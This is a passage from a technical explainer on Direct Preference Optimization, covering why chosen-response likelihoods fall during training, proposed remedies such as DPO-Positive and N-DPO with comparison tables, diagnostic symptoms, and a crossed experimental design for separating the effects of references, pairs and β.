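Sampling pairs from the policy has a similar benefit, because the policy's own responses are seldom very unlikely. But it doesn't prevent the displacement caused by similar responses, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models wrote their own pairs.

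### When a decline is expected

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the chosen responses should become less likely in a normal run. For any policy, the average change in log-probability over responses from the reference is

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), with y drawn from π_ref

which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own output and their average must fall. In a test with Pythia-2.8B, the chosen responses did become less likely after such fine-tuning, but without it they stayed more likely than under the reference.

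Song and colleagues object that, in the usual procedure, the reference generates both responses, so the formula applies to the two together. In the worked example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the skewed reference, the best policy lowers the log-probability of the reference's responses by 0.27 on average. If labellers compare two responses from that reference, the average log-probability falls by only 0.08 for the chosen responses and by 0.46 for the rejected ones. Expected reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06.

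So even perfect training can make chosen responses less likely. But the formula also holds for a policy that has learned to write nonsense, so we cannot use it to establish that a particular decline is healthy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies another harmless cause. DPO raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often than the current implicit reward predicts, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons can become less likely if the predicted rate is 80%.

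Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether keeping the probability of the chosen responses high makes a model better. They trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. The best models had mid-range log-probabilities for the chosen responses and mid-range margins. Models with higher log-probabilities recalled facts better on two question-answering tests, while those with lower log-probabilities wrote more varied answers. The main quality score came from a reward model, so it may not match what people prefer.

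Answers can improve while the log-probability of the training responses falls, partly because the fall is often concentrated in a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured the change in each token's log-probability when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the most negative change in a response was typically around −10. One such token can account for much of a response's decline. When the model generates its own answer, it can produce a different token at that point and continue much as before.

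### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term, as CPO and ORPO do. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron were also trained with one. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised them further. However, the term also trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, including their faults.

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and others proposed, acts only when a chosen response falls below its reference probability. It subtracts

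λ × max( 0, log π_ref(y_c|x) − log π_θ(y_c|x) )

from the difference between the log-ratios. In the opening example with λ = 1, the policy that raises the chosen response keeps its loss of 0.08, but the loss of the policy that lowers both rises to 0.47. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method as especially useful when the two responses differ by only a few words. It also penalises the harmless declines that a good run can produce.

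Im and colleagues instead try to preserve the combined probability of the two responses. Suppose a reference gives the rejected, chosen and unseen responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A policy with 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, because both make the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one. The penalty is the squared log of the ratio of the pair's combined probability to its reference value. It is zero for the first policy, which keeps the combined probability at 0.7, and 0.72 for the second, which lowers it to 0.3. Their method, N-DPO, uses average log-probabilities per token for real responses.

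The three remedies were compared after training on UltraFeedback. "Chat" is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, and "tests" is the change in average score across seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral-7B: chat | Tests | Llama-3.1-8B: chat | Tests | OLMo-7B: chat | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | – | 18.8 | – | 4.5 | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.8 | 21.7 | −3.2 | 9.0 | −1.6 |
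| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1 | +3.9 | 4.1 | +0.5 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | +0.8 | 15.9 | +1.4 | 4.4 | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −1.0 | 25.0 | +3.0 | 9.9 | +0.7 |

DPO-Positive protected the test scores but lost all of DPO's gain in chat. The supervised term also lowered chat scores, but the Llama run seems to have failed, because that model's implicit reward ranked only 38% of held-out pairs correctly. A better-tuned supervised term might lower chat scores less. Im and colleagues note that their analysis and penalty do not extend to training with fresh pairs.

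Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an RLHF objective with a different penalty, which applies only to changes in the probabilities of responses in the data. The penalty is proportional to t·log t, where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, so it is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as any in the data, the policy that maximises this objective cuts every response in the data to 37% of its reference probability or less. The DPO loss permits such a drop, but the proof doesn't show that training will produce one.

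SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses ½(log t)², where t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. This function is lowest when the probability has not changed. In reported tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO produced less displacement than DPO and similar quality. However, it tightly limits improvement, because its implicit reward, β·(log t)/t, peaks when a response is only 2.7 times as likely as before.

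Other proposals weaken the downward push. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the rejected response has too much influence because the loss uses logarithms. Halving the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen one's from 0.3 to 0.6. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives each response a separate weight that depends only on its own probability, so the push on a rejected response can fade while the chosen one's probability continues to rise. Hybrid preference optimisation penalises drift on the policy's own samples, which requires generating them.

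Filtering doesn't change the loss, but it may discard most of the data, and the discarded pairs can contain fine distinctions that a developer wants the model to learn. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum. Its method beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term on Llama-3-8B. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as comparison signals about a hidden objective instead of fitting the DPO loss to them. Filtering is easier to justify for safety data, because teaching a preference between two refusals is rarely worth the risk of making both less likely.

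### Symptoms and their causes

Developers should measure the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs, and sample a few hundred new responses at each checkpoint. They can use the samples to measure output length, refusal rate, win rate and KL divergence from the reference policy. The implicit rewards in standard training logs cannot replace this KL measurement, because they cover only responses in the data.

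| Symptom | Likely cause | Measurement that tells causes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both log-probabilities fall, but the win rate rises | Expected decline, or a few outlying tokens | Change in each token's log-probability |
| Both log-probabilities and the win rate fall | Pairing: the responses are too similar. Response source: the rejected ones were already very unlikely | CHES scores, and log-probabilities of the rejected responses before training |
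| KL keeps rising while the win rate falls | β is too small, or training is too long | Win rate at earlier checkpoints and at a larger β |
| KL and the win rate hardly change | β is too large, or the reference gives most pairs little weight | Pair weights at the first step, which are all 0.5 if the starting model is the reference |
| Outputs grow longer | Pairing: chosen responses are longer. β: the end-of-sequence token has become too unlikely | Lengths within pairs, and the end-of-sequence probability at several values of β |
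| Refusal rate falls | Pairing: many pairs contain two refusals. Labels: judges preferred compliance | Log-probability of chosen refusals, and the number of pairs in which compliance beat refusal |
| Text becomes repetitive or switches language | Response source: unlikely rejected responses. β is too small | Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens |
| Ranking accuracy is high, but the win rate is flat | Response source: the pairs do not resemble the policy's responses | New labels on the policy's own responses |

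Shi and colleagues measured the entropy and total probability of the ten most likely tokens during training. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose early and then fell, and the win rate often changed direction at the same point. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the tokens' total probability shrank, which makes text more random. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between output length and the log-probability of the chosen responses, so developers have to track length separately.

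### A crossed test of references and pairs

It is rarely possible to tell from a single failed run what went wrong, because the reference, the pairs and β all affect how much each response's probability changes. Testing them in different combinations can separate their effects. In the following plan, every run starts from the same model, M.

1. Use two references, M itself and a stronger model from the same family.
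2. Use two sets of pairs with the same prompts, labeller and number of pairs. One set comes from an existing dataset, and M writes both responses in the other.
3. Train each of the four combinations with β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 1, which makes 16 runs. The wide range matters because M usually needs a small β as its own reference, while stronger references have worked best near 1.
4. Keep the learning rate and number of steps fixed, and save several checkpoints from each run.
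5. Choose the best β for each combination on one set of prompts, then measure win rates against M on 2,000 others. Repeat the four best runs with two more random seeds.

The same β allows different amounts of change with different references. The fairest way to compare runs is therefore by their win rates at the same KL, measured from M for every run, even if another model was the reference.

Suppose the best win rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

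| | Existing dataset | M's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| M as reference | 55% | 63% |
| Stronger model as reference | 61% | 64% |

M's own responses add 8 points to the win rate with M as the reference but only 3 with the stronger reference. With 2,000 prompts per win rate, the difference between two runs has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so it should exceed about 3 points before it counts as evidence. The two gains differ by 5 points, which is just large enough to count, given a sampling error of about 2.2. This would suggest that the stronger reference and the new pairs fix much of the same problem, perhaps by reducing the influence of dataset pairs that M cannot learn. The developer could then adopt whichever costs less.

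Other patterns would point elsewhere:

| Pattern | What it would show | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One set of pairs wins with both references at the same KL | The pairs matter more than the reference | Keep the responses and change the pairing rule |
| One reference wins with both sets, even at the same KL | The reference gives useful weights to the pairs | Compare the pairs whose weights differ most |
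| A reference wins at the same β but not at the same KL | It only changed how far the policy moved | Keep the simpler reference and tune β |
| All four combinations peak at a similar KL and then decline | β or training length is the main problem | Stop near the peak |
| One set does best at small KL and the other at large KL | The first set is less reliable far from M | Label responses from the later checkpoints |
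| Refusals fall with only one set of pairs | That set causes the loss of refusals | Remove pairs of two refusals and repeat one run |
| Every run is worse than M | The cause is something all runs share | Check the labels, lower the learning rate and rebalance the pair counts, which can reverse a preference |

The two sets of pairs differ in who wrote the responses, but they may also differ in quality gap, length and similarity. If training on one set gives better results, the developer should match the sets on these measures and repeat the comparison at the best β before concluding that who wrote the responses made the difference.
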